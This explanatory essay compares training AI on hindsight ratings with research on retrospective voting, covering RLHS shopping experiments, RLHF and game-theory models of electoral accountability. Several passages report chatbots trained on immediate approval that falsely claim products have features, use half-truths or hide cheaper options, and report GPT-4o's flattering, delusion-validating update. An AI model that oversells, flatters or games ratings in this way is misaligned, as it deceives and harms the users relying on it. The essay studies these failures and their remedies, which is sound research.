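# Training AI on hindsight approval, and what research on retrospective voting says about it

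## What hindsight approval is, and why elections are evidence about it

Hindsight approval is the rating a person gives an AI system's action after seeing some or all of its results. Developers have mostly trained AI assistants on immediate approval, the rating a person gives at the end of the interaction, when they can only guess at the results. Elections have long been closer to hindsight approval, because many voters judge a government by how things went while it governed. Political scientists have spent more than half a century studying how well those voters do it.

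A shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap between immediate and hindsight ratings. The 200 participants, recruited online, chose products with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of items that left out the features, so the chatbot was the only source of information about them. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose to keep the item or return it. A chatbot trained on immediate approval averaged 3.74 in the first rating and 2.65 in the second. Its regret rate, based on the decisions to keep or return, was 0.64. Another chatbot, trained on ratings that took account of simulated outcomes, averaged 3.69 in the first rating and 3.71 in the second, with a regret rate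 of 0.23.

A developer who saw only the checkout ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. But the participants were role-playing, and they read about the outcome instead of living with a television for a year.

### How ratings become behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method for training AI models on human ratings. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of comparing two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No rule settles which poem is better, so developers use human preferences as an indirect measure of what they want.

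Developers begin by fine-tuning a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. From thousands of such picks they train a reward model, a second model that takes in a piece of text and puts out a single number. The standard rule for fitting it, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

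P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' picks as closely as possible. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

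Asking for ratings later changes only how the comparisons are collected, and the rest of the process can stay the same. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot trained on immediate approval says that two of them do, while the one trained with hindsight says that none does. A shopper who cannot check the specifications may well prefer the first answer when buying and the second after delivery. These two choices push the reward model's scores in opposite directions, and training then shifts the language model towards the answers that score higher.

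Developers ask for feedback early mainly because it is cheap. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, points out that labels from a single session cost little and are easy to optimise, whereas developers rarely measure longer-run outcomes and struggle to turn them into a plentiful training signal. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces the habit to the 2017 work that founded RLHF, in which people made rapid comparisons with little connection to any later use. In August 2026, *Long-term Measurements* (2026) described existing reinforcement learning for language models as still counting only immediate preferences.

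### Where the idea came from

The idea of judging an AI system with hindsight is older than RLHF for chatbots. In a December 2014 essay, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that would take whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The agent would have to predict most of these ratings, so Christiano could give the hypothetical overseer resources that no real rater has at the moment of decision, including powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and "the benefit of hindsight".

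Christiano also described how such ratings can go wrong. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer will know for certain whether the bridge holds. If the overseer gives 1 to the action that turns out best and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so the agent crosses, however terrible a collapse would be. Christiano suggested either rewarding the action that was best given what the agent could have known, or making the penalty for a wrong crossing match the damage. A rating of −1,000 for a collapse, for instance, would lower the expected rating of crossing to about −9. Hindsight gives the overseer better information, but the overseer still needs a sensible way to rate risks.

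Delayed rewards came up again in 2022, this time as a forecast of what AI companies would do. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* imagined a company, Magma, that trains a powerful model, Alex, on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. Cotra argued that an AI takeover was likely if the company raced ahead with only basic safety measures. In the discussion beneath the essay, one contributor expected Magma to compute rewards as long after the fact as possible by default. The company would give Alex a best-guess reward at once, so that training did not stall, and keep correcting it as more information came in. Late rewards would be attractive partly for commercial reasons, because they would make the model better at long-range planning. Another contributor had expected a company in a hurry to favour quick training, and worried that late rewards might produce a model that cared about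 outcomes months away, which is close to what a dangerous system would need.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to get some of the benefit of hindsight approval without waiting for outcomes. An overseer estimates how much each action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training adds that estimate to the immediate reward and optimises each step for the sum, with no credit for anything that happens later. This gives the agent no incentive to learn a long scheme that the overseer cannot follow, because the steps of the scheme get no credit for its eventual reward. But the method depends entirely on the overseer's foresight, which may be poor, as the shopper's was at the checkout.

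### Retrospective voting

Retrospective voting means voting for or against those in office according to how things went while they governed. Incumbents tend to win re-election in good times and lose in bad ones. *Quality Control*, Hart and Matthews's book of experiments on the subject, describes this as one of the most widespread regularities in political behaviour. Researchers have found voters holding governments to account for economic growth, the conduct of wars and preparations for natural disasters.

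Three American works shaped the field. V. O. Key's *The Responsible Electorate* (1966) used surveys to argue that people who switched parties between elections mostly had sensible reasons and were judging the government's record. Gerald Kramer (1971) compared the national vote for the House of Representatives from 1896 to 1964 with economic statistics, and found that the president's party lost votes when real incomes fell. Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981) treated party loyalty as partly a running tally of a voter's past judgements of the parties.

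Ronald Reagan put the idea in its best-known form when he asked viewers of a 1980 presidential debate, "are you better off than you were four years ago?" Voters can answer that without a view on monetary policy or either party's programme, which is much of the question's appeal as a way of holding governments to account. However, a 2012 analysis for the polling company YouGov suggested that people's votes fit a comparison with six months ago better than one with four years ago.

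Researchers also disagree about the purpose of such a vote. In Key's account, voters sanction, punishing bad results so that the next government has a reason to produce good ones. In later models, voters select, treating past results as signs of competence and keeping the people who seem good at the job. AI development can involve both. Training on ratings works like a sanction because it changes the agent, while a developer who compares two finished models and releases the better one is selecting.

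Elections are relevant to AI ratings because voters and raters do the same mental work. Hart and Matthews divide this work into integration, which is reducing a stream of information to an overall impression, and appraisal, which is deciding whether that impression is good or bad. A voter who cares about grocery prices sees years of receipts and news reports, has to weigh them somehow, and then has to decide what level of prices counts as good performance by the governor. Someone rating an AI financial adviser after following its advice for a year would face much the same problem.

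| | Hindsight approval of an AI system | Retrospective voting |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A rater or user | The electorate |
| Agent | The AI system | The office-holder or governing party |
| Results | What followed from the system's advice or work | Incomes, prices, wars, disasters and public services during the term |
| Horizon | Minutes to years, as the developer chooses | The term of office, often four years |
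| Verdict | A rating or comparison | A vote |
| Consequence | Training makes similar behaviour more or less likely | Re-election or removal |

Elections are only a rough match for training on hindsight approval. A developer can collect millions of ratings instead of waiting years for a single election result. Rewards can also vary in size and apply to a single action, whereas a vote can only keep or replace the office-holder. And developers choose their raters and can train them, pay them and show them evidence, but an electorate is whoever turns out to vote.

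These differences affect how far each kind of voting study carries over to AI training. Studies of real elections observe voters who lived with the results, which hardly any AI experiment can do. But recessions aren't randomly assigned, and it is hard to separate a government's effect on the economy from everything else that moved it. Experiments avoid that problem, but they are scarce. Hart and Matthews searched the political science literature in early 2022 and found 34 published articles with experimental tests of retrospective voting, all but four of them from after 2010. Most gave participants a ready-made summary of performance, which removed the hard part of the task, working out performance for themselves. An exception is a 2012 game by Gregory Huber and colleagues, in which participants watched sixteen payments arrive from an "allocator" and then decided whether to keep that allocator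 or draw another at random. Because the game has no parties or policies, its findings about how people judge performance should apply about as well to someone rating software as to a voter.

### Approval now, approval later and long-term interests

A person can approve of something both now and later and still be worse off for it. Immediate approval, later approval and actual benefit can each differ from the others.

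The shopping experiment can show this because the researchers wrote the shoppers' requirements and could score each decision without asking anyone's opinion. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable items divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Users of the chatbot trained on immediate approval scored −0.16 on average, slightly worse than if they had bought nothing, even though they had rated it 3.74 out of 5. Users of the chatbot trained with hindsight averaged 0.43.

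User feedback on real conversations hints at the same split. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up at above-baseline rates. This is weaker evidence than a scored purchase, because the conversations were flagged for potential harm, and the paper notes that people may have a robust desire to defer.

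Later approval can miss a person's interests as well. Participants who bought nothing in the shopping experiment received no further information before their second rating. Someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would never have found out, so the later rating could not reflect the loss. A later rating can also change because the rater has changed. Reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, but Lambert objects that human preferences change constantly with experience. If a rating falls after six months, the results may have been disappointing, or the person may now want something else.

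What counts as a person's long-term interests is itself in dispute. One answer is welfare over a lifetime, the sum of how well things go for the person at each moment. Liang and colleagues define utility in a similar shape, over a stretch of time long enough for the results to arrive:

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ)

At each time t, r scores the state of the world s_t and the person's action a_t by that person's own preferences θ, and the discount factor γ gives later scores less weight. If γ is 0.9 a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 35 percent of the same benefit today, so two people who agree on every fact about a life could still disagree about which advice served it best if they use different values of γ.

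Another answer is informed preference, which is what the person would choose if they knew the relevant facts. Hindsight approval comes fairly close to this because the results are among those facts. It falls short when the judge never sees what the alternative would have led to, as with the shopper who went home without a television.

A more demanding answer is the person's considered values, which are what they would endorse after thinking hard about what matters, including which of their own desires they would rather not have. Someone may enjoy every hour with an AI companion and know exactly how it is affecting their friendships, but still wish they wanted it less.

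Of the three, existing studies measure informed preference best, but only in small tasks where the researchers know the right answer in advance. They measure lifetime welfare through proxies. Voting research uses income and growth, and *Long-term Measurements* proposes tracking signs such as users losing their own skills and feeding that information back into training. Considered values have no comparable measure, partly because the reflection meant to reveal them can change them. Christiano worried that a person who thought for long enough might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced of living in a simulation, so he preferred to ask what the overseer would say after a few hours at a desk under ordinary conditions.

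## How a later verdict corrects a mistaken first impression

Someone who rates advice before acting on it is partly rating how well they expect it to work. A shopper who gives a chatbot five stars at the checkout, for example, expects the television to have the right features. Liang and colleagues argue that immediate approval is unreliable because these expectations rest largely on what the chatbot has just told people. A chatbot can get a higher rating by giving better advice, but it is often easier to make people more optimistic about the advice it gives.

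### Why false optimism pays

Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution, and the listing for the cheapest television doesn't mention resolution. There is a 30 percent chance that it has 8K. A suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot gives the true odds, the shopper expects −0.4 from buying and doesn't buy. If the chatbot says the television has 8K, the shopper might be 90 percent sure that it does, expect 0.8, buy it and leave a high rating, even though the purchase is still worth −0.4 on average.

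Liang and colleagues call the shopper's expectation the foresight value:

Foresight value = expected U(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Here s is the state of the world, including the television's real resolution, z is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and θ is the shopper's preferences. The function b gives the probability the shopper assigns to each possible state of the world. The chatbot's words change z, which changes b, so they can raise the foresight value of buying from −0.4 to 0.8 without changing the television.

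If over-optimistic answers get high ratings, training will make them more common, even if nobody intends it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being useful once someone optimises for it.

Training on immediate satisfaction can greatly increase a model's false claims. In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up to the shopping research, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, before and after such training. They controlled the information the model had about the cheapest item in each shopping scenario. When the item lacked the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed that it had the feature 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate of false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The researchers also estimated what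 the model treated as true, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Those estimates changed less than its claims did, so training had mainly made the model's claims depend less on what it treated as true.

Training also made half-truths more damaging. An example of a half-truth is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. The researchers estimated that an answer containing a half-truth lowered the shopper's utility by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, on a scale from −1 for the worst purchase to 1 for the best. A buyer who saw what arrived might reject such an answer, even though a rater who checked every sentence for accuracy would approve it.

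### Immediate approval in released chatbots

OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. An update to GPT-4o, then its main model, made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

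Most of OpenAI's checks before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It finished rolling out the update on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the old version.

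In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That is a step towards hindsight approval, although a user can stay satisfied for months without finding out whether the advice was good.

The episode fits the argument about forecasts but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. A user who hears that a weak business plan is brilliant will overestimate its prospects, and events may correct that. But people also enjoy compliments whatever they expect to follow from them, which is a simpler explanation for some of the behaviour. *Position* similarly argues that ratings from a single session favour emotional relief and smooth conversation, which a model can often supply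 by agreeing with the user. Hindsight corrects a rating raised by a compliment only if something later makes the user think less of the compliment.

The harm can be far worse than a bad purchase. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. According to the investigation, OpenAI had tuned the chatbot to increase use. That is a different target from thumbs-up ratings, but it is just as immediate.

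*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison from Meta. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in whether the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28 percent more. Both scored lower on separate measures of helpfulness and safety, with a larger drop in helpfulness for the 0.3 version. The tone also became bubblier. When pushed too far, the training produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart as they end a conversation.

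When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using the chatbot in the second week were 8 percent higher. Meta chose hearts partly for that reason. But people can return to a chatbot without benefiting from it, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

### Rating after a simulated result

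The obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later, and an early workshop version of the shopping research presented the idea as "simply delaying human feedback". Waiting is slow, though, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice can be unethical. The full method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), therefore shows the rater a simulated result. Liang and colleagues published it in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026. In the shopping version, training works like this:

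1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product, and the customer has to ask for whatever they need from it.
2. The customer thinks over the conversation and buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
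4. With the result in view, the customer compares the chatbot's service with that of a rival store's chatbot and picks the better one.
5. A training algorithm uses 10,000 of these comparisons to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

Without step 3, this would be ordinary training on immediate approval. The main experiments used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as both the customer and the world model.

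The new quantity that the customer is now judging is the hindsight value:

Hindsight value = expected U(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The hindsight value differs from the foresight value only in the source of s, which now comes from the world model's probabilities P given its own information w, which excludes the conversation. The shopper's state of mind z still matters, because it affects what the shopper buys. But the chatbot's claims no longer affect the probability that the television has 8K resolution. In the earlier example, the false assurance leads to a purchase with a hindsight value of −0.4 and the honest answer leads to a value of 0, so training favours honesty.

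Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model makes mistakes. Its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the rater. But a consistent mistake can still teach the chatbot to give bad advice. If the world model wrongly predicted that televisions with no stated resolution usually turn out to be 8K, training would reward the chatbot for recommending them.

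### How far ahead the judge has to see

A television reveals its resolution on the first evening. Other advice takes longer to play out, and Liang and colleagues work out how much a judge can miss by stopping early. They use the utility U defined earlier, with its discount factor γ, and suppose that the judge sees only the first N steps after the interaction. When the judge compares two AI systems on that basis, the error in the difference between them is at most:

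γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at any one step. The bound comes from adding up the differences in reward at the later steps, which the judge doesn't see. At each of these steps, the two systems' rewards can differ by at most r_max − r_min. The weights on these steps are γ^(N+1), γ^(N+2) and so on, which sum to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

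The largest possible difference over the whole future is (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ). The possible error, as a share of that difference, is γ^(N+1). With a horizon of 20 steps, this share is about 11 percent if γ is 0.9 and 81 percent if γ is 0.99. Reducing it to 11 percent at γ = 0.99 takes a horizon of about 219 steps.

If a step is a day, someone with a γ of 0.9 gives a day one week away about half the weight of today, and someone with a γ of 0.99 gives about half weight to a day ten weeks away. Neither is unusually patient, yet a verdict after 20 days could miss most of what matters to the second person. The bound is a worst case, because early results often predict later ones. A television with a poor picture, for example, disappoints on the first night and every night after. The bound matters most when early and late effects point in opposite directions, as with a diet that takes weight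 off quickly and then fails.

This bound leads to a theorem about the judge's choices, which assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule. Under that rule, the judge makes random mistakes, but fewer of them as the gap between the two systems' records grows. A number β measures how reliably the judge spots a gap. Suppose β is 1 and one system is better by 1 over the long run. A judge who saw everything would prefer that system 73 percent of the time. If stopping early can distort the gap by up to 0.5, that figure could fall anywhere from 62 to 82 percent. As N grows, the range narrows toward 73 percent.

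So a long enough horizon brings this judge's verdicts as close as anyone likes to those of a judge who sees the whole future. But the judge in the theorem adds up every step correctly and gives each its proper weight. Real people often don't, for instance when they judge a long period mostly by its end. A longer horizon doesn't correct that error, and it gives them more steps to add up.

The bound also has no term for mistakes in the simulation. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested language models as world models for AI agents that operate computers and found them unreliable over long horizons. Such models sometimes make things up, and errors can compound from one step to the next. Suppose a simulator gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake. A 20-step simulation would be entirely correct about 67 percent of the time, and a 219-step simulation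 about 1 percent of the time. Extending a simulation therefore shows the judge more of the consequences, but less reliably. The near-perfect verdicts in the theorem require real results or an almost perfect simulator.

### What happened in the experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The results were similar in all three. As training on immediate approval went on, simulated customers became more satisfied while their true utility fell. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and true utility.

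The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7b, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them, whereas in DPO (direct preference optimisation) the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Algorithm | What the customer saw before rating | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
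| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | A result from the large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | A result from the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | A result from the large world model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An unsuitable purchase scores −1, the lowest possible score, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Customers still gave the chatbot almost perfect ratings. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO under immediate approval, plausibly because a model that keeps trying new answers can find more pleasing ones. The smaller world model simulated results less accurately but kept most of the benefit, which supports the claim that the simulator needn't be perfect, at least when it predicts only one step.

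The hindsight score of 0.18 is still low, partly because some scenarios had no suitable product and the best possible score in those was 0.

Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8b only on shopping, then ran it on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. Its average accuracy on questions designed to catch made-up answers rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate approval. On a measure of how far its answers shifted to suit the user's preferences, the original model scored 0.685, the hindsight version 0.667 and the immediate-approval version 0.700. These changes are modest but in the expected direction.

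All those customers were language models. To test how well the model stood in for people, the researchers showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people and asked which of two stores they preferred. The model's choice matched the majority's every time, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95 percent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a majority vote doesn't show how much individual shoppers disagree.

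The 200-person study is stronger evidence because real people made the choices. The two chatbots' ratings were nearly equal at first, but the one trained with hindsight scored about a point higher once people knew the results. A hundred people used each chatbot, spread over ten scenarios. But the conversations were limited, because participants picked questions from a short menu and read pre-generated replies. The median participant finished in just under five minutes.

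In the study, users' immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot rose and fell with true utility, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings can be informative while a chatbot is truthful and stop being informative once training has taught it to oversell. A developer who confirmed that ratings tracked quality on an honest model could not assume that they would still do so after the model was trained on them.

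### From a television to everyday advice

Even in the shop, training with hindsight didn't penalize one kind of misleading answer. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Dishwasher A costs $950 and dishwasher B costs $770, and both have adjustable racks. Dishwasher C costs $584, but its listing doesn't mention the racks. The chatbot trained on immediate approval claims that C has them, and the customer buys it. The chatbot trained with hindsight presents A as the only suitable model, so the customer buys A and pays $180 more than B costs.

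That customer gets adjustable racks, never learns about B, and has no reason to complain. The purchase scores 0.81 in true utility, a much smaller loss than from buying an unsuitable dishwasher, but the rating gives the chatbot no reason to do better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training, which they call partial hindsight because the customer sees the result for the chosen product only, may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. In simulation they can also provide "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything about all three products, but outside a simulation people rarely see what they passed up. A later verdict can remove the reward for overselling the chosen option but still reward a chatbot for disparaging the alternatives or keeping quiet about them.

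Follow-up work has described the problem more than it has tested the remedy. *Machine Bullshit* came from the same research group and reused its trained models, so it is not an independent replication. The nearest thing to a test in daily life is *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2026. They built a browser extension called BITE that prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happened and again when a related email turned up. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in each pair.

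Most changes were for the worse. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, and accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant, an estate agent, had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues before one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another said that the repeated surveys had made her more wary of the chatbot's habit of affirming her. This is a problem for measuring hindsight approval, because surveying people repeatedly can change how they rate the chatbot.

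The evidence is weak in other ways. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = .045), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five kinds of rating. Homework made up 69 percent of the conversations. A related email doesn't prove that the person had acted on the advice or seen any result. The study shows that people sometimes think less of an answer two days later, but it didn't train a model on the later ratings, so it can't show that doing so would help.

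A large British trial shows that personal advice is harder to judge in hindsight than a television. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people to discuss a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes or to chat with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem reported following GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group.

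The researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better, which is close to a hindsight rating. Those who had followed personal advice scored it about a point higher, out of 5, than those who hadn't. People who had followed suggestions about their hobbies gave them the same extra point, and the problem group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's, but a developer who saw only the ratings of personal advice might conclude that it had worked. Perhaps people who were ready to change something were more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better anyway. The trial shows that people can be unable to tell whether advice helped even after several weeks. A shopper can check a television against its specification, but these people couldn't see how those weeks would have gone without the conversation. The trial covered only one short conversation with one model,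 so it doesn't show that AI advice is useless.

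## What a judge who looks only at results can achieve in theory

Voters, like the people in the British trial of GPT-4o's advice, see how things turned out but not how much the agent contributed. They can see prices and wages, but not how hard the government worked or how lucky it was. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have used game theory to work out how well an agent will behave when the judge sees little more than results and can only keep the agent or replace it.

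### Setting the threshold

Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986) wrote the founding models of how high voters should set the standard for re-election. In Ferejohn's model, as Gieczewski and Li (2023) describe it, a leader first sees how favourable conditions are and then chooses how much effort to make. The result is effort multiplied by conditions. The voter sees only the result and re-elects the leader if it reaches a threshold, K. Otherwise an identical replacement takes over.

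Suppose that conditions are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that staying in office is worth 100 units of effort to the leader. With K at 50 and conditions at 0.8, the leader needs 62.5 units of effort, makes exactly that much and stays. With conditions at 0.4, reaching 50 would take 125 units. That is more than the job is worth, so the leader makes no effort at all and loses the election. In general, the leader tries only when conditions are at least K/100, which gives:

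Average result = K × (1 − K/100)

| Threshold | How often the leader tries | Average effort | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% of terms | 23 | 9 |
| 50 | 50% of terms | 35 | 25 |
| 90 | 10% of terms | 9 | 9 |

Leaders can meet a threshold of 10 with little effort when conditions are good, but they usually can't reach 90, so at that threshold they give up. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, describes the choice as a trade-off between how much voters get and how often they get it.

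Even at the best threshold, 50, voters throw out half of all leaders for bad luck, although the replacements are no better. A voter who could also see the conditions could demand nearly 100 units of effort every time, for an average result of about 50. In this example, a voter who judges by results alone gets only half of what the leader could have delivered.

The example fixes the value of office at 100, but over many terms that value depends on how strict voters will be later. Ferejohn concluded that voters should keep the same threshold in every term. Gieczewski and Li found that his derivation mistakenly left out the effect of future thresholds on effort today. If leaders expect an easier standard later, office is worth more to them and they work harder now to keep it. In a version where conditions vary evenly, as above, and defeated leaders never return, the best rule gives the leader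 a 50 percent chance of re-election in the first term. The chance rises to about 62 percent in the second and levels off near 68 percent.

### Rewarding the past or choosing for the future

Ferejohn's voters can carry out their threat to remove a leader who missed the threshold because every politician is the same. They are equally well off whether they keep the leader or replace him. James Fearon's 1999 chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* examines what happens when politicians differ and voters have to use a single vote both to sanction poor performance and to select good politicians.

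Suppose voters have promised to remove any governor who scores below 50, and a governor scores 48. Weak governors usually do much worse than that, so voters now think there is a 55 percent chance that this one is competent, compared with 50 percent for the challenger. The past term is over, and voters have a better chance of getting a competent governor if they break their promise. A governor who can foresee this won't take the threshold seriously. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) explain in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that Fearon's argument applies as long as past results carry even a little information about future ones. Rational voters will use that information, so they can't commit to the rule that would draw the most effort from the governor.

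Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show that voters would nearly always be better off if they could commit to some threshold slightly stricter or more lenient than their rational one. The rational threshold is already the best one for selection, so moving it slightly hardly affects the quality of the people they choose, but it does change how politicians behave beforehand.

The two aims don't always conflict. If the worst politicians are the ones who slack off whenever they can, voting out a slacker both punishes poor conduct and improves the next government.

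### Deciding before the results arrive

Elections often come before voters can tell whether a policy worked. In 2001 Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of pandering, which occurs when a leader chooses the policy voters believe is best for them despite knowing that another is better. In the model, more able leaders have better information. Voters want an able leader and may or may not learn how the policy turned out before they vote.

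In a simplified example, policy A has a 70 percent chance of being right and policy B has a 30 percent chance, and voters know these odds. Half of all leaders are able and always know which policy is right. The rest rely on advice that is right 80 percent of the time. If all leaders follow their information, able leaders choose A 70 percent of the time and the others choose it 62 percent of the time. Voters who see only that a leader chose B therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the leader is able from 50 percent to 44 percent, and they prefer an untried challenger.

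Now consider a less able leader whose advice favours B. Taking the advice and the original odds together, B has a 63 percent chance of being right. A leader who chooses B wins re-election only if results arrive in time and prove the choice right. A leader who chooses A wins unless results arrive and prove it wrong. If f is the chance that results arrive before the vote:

Chance of winning with B = 0.63 × f

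Chance of winning with A = 1 − 0.63 × f

B gives the better chance of re-election only when f is above about 79 percent. Below that, a leader who cares only about re-election chooses A despite believing that B is probably right. This is the formal case for delaying the vote, which leaves more time for results to arrive.

In an article for Stanford's business school about Shotts's research, Snyder (2011) gives Earl Warren as a real example. Warren was governor of California and faced a difficult re-election campaign in 1950, at the height of the McCarthy era. He championed a law requiring state employees to swear that they were not Communists, seven months after denouncing a similar demand on university staff. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably achieve little. Warren's change of position illustrates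 the model but can't test it, especially since the evidence about his motives comes partly from his own later account.

An unreliable early report can be worse than none. Snyder also describes a model by Scott Ashworth and Shotts in which unbiased journalists sometimes make mistakes. A politician who favours a good but unpopular policy may drop it for fear that the press will wrongly call it a failure. Journalists who criticise only when the evidence is overwhelming can sometimes make such a policy safer to choose. But on the whole, informative media reduce pandering.

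Delay can't help with results that arrive after the vote. In *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, Bonfiglioli and Gancia find that incumbents spend too little on costly policies with future returns because they want to look competent now. In their model, greater uncertainty makes politicians less short-sighted, presumably because voters read less into any one result.

### When no verdict is better than an early one

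If an early verdict makes officials pander, it may be better not to have one. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole compare elected politicians with officials whom voters can't remove, such as judges with life tenure. Each official makes two decisions, and politicians face an election between the two. Officials know which choice is right for the public. A share c of them want that choice, and the rest want the opposite. The public thinks one choice is more likely to be right, and p is the chance that it is.

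The table shows the expected number of right decisions out of two when politicians strongly want to stay in office.

| Who decides | Right decisions | If p = 0.6 and c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2p | 1.2 |
| A politician, with no results before the vote | p + c | 1.4 |
| An official with tenure | 2c | 1.6 |
| A politician, with results likely before the vote | 1 + c | 1.8 |

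If no results arrive before the vote, the politician makes the popular choice first and then does as they please after re-election. A referendum or a tenured official, whichever is better, always does at least as well. If results are likely to arrive in time, even a politician who wants the opposite of what is good for the public makes the right first choice, because they would probably lose the election after a wrong one.

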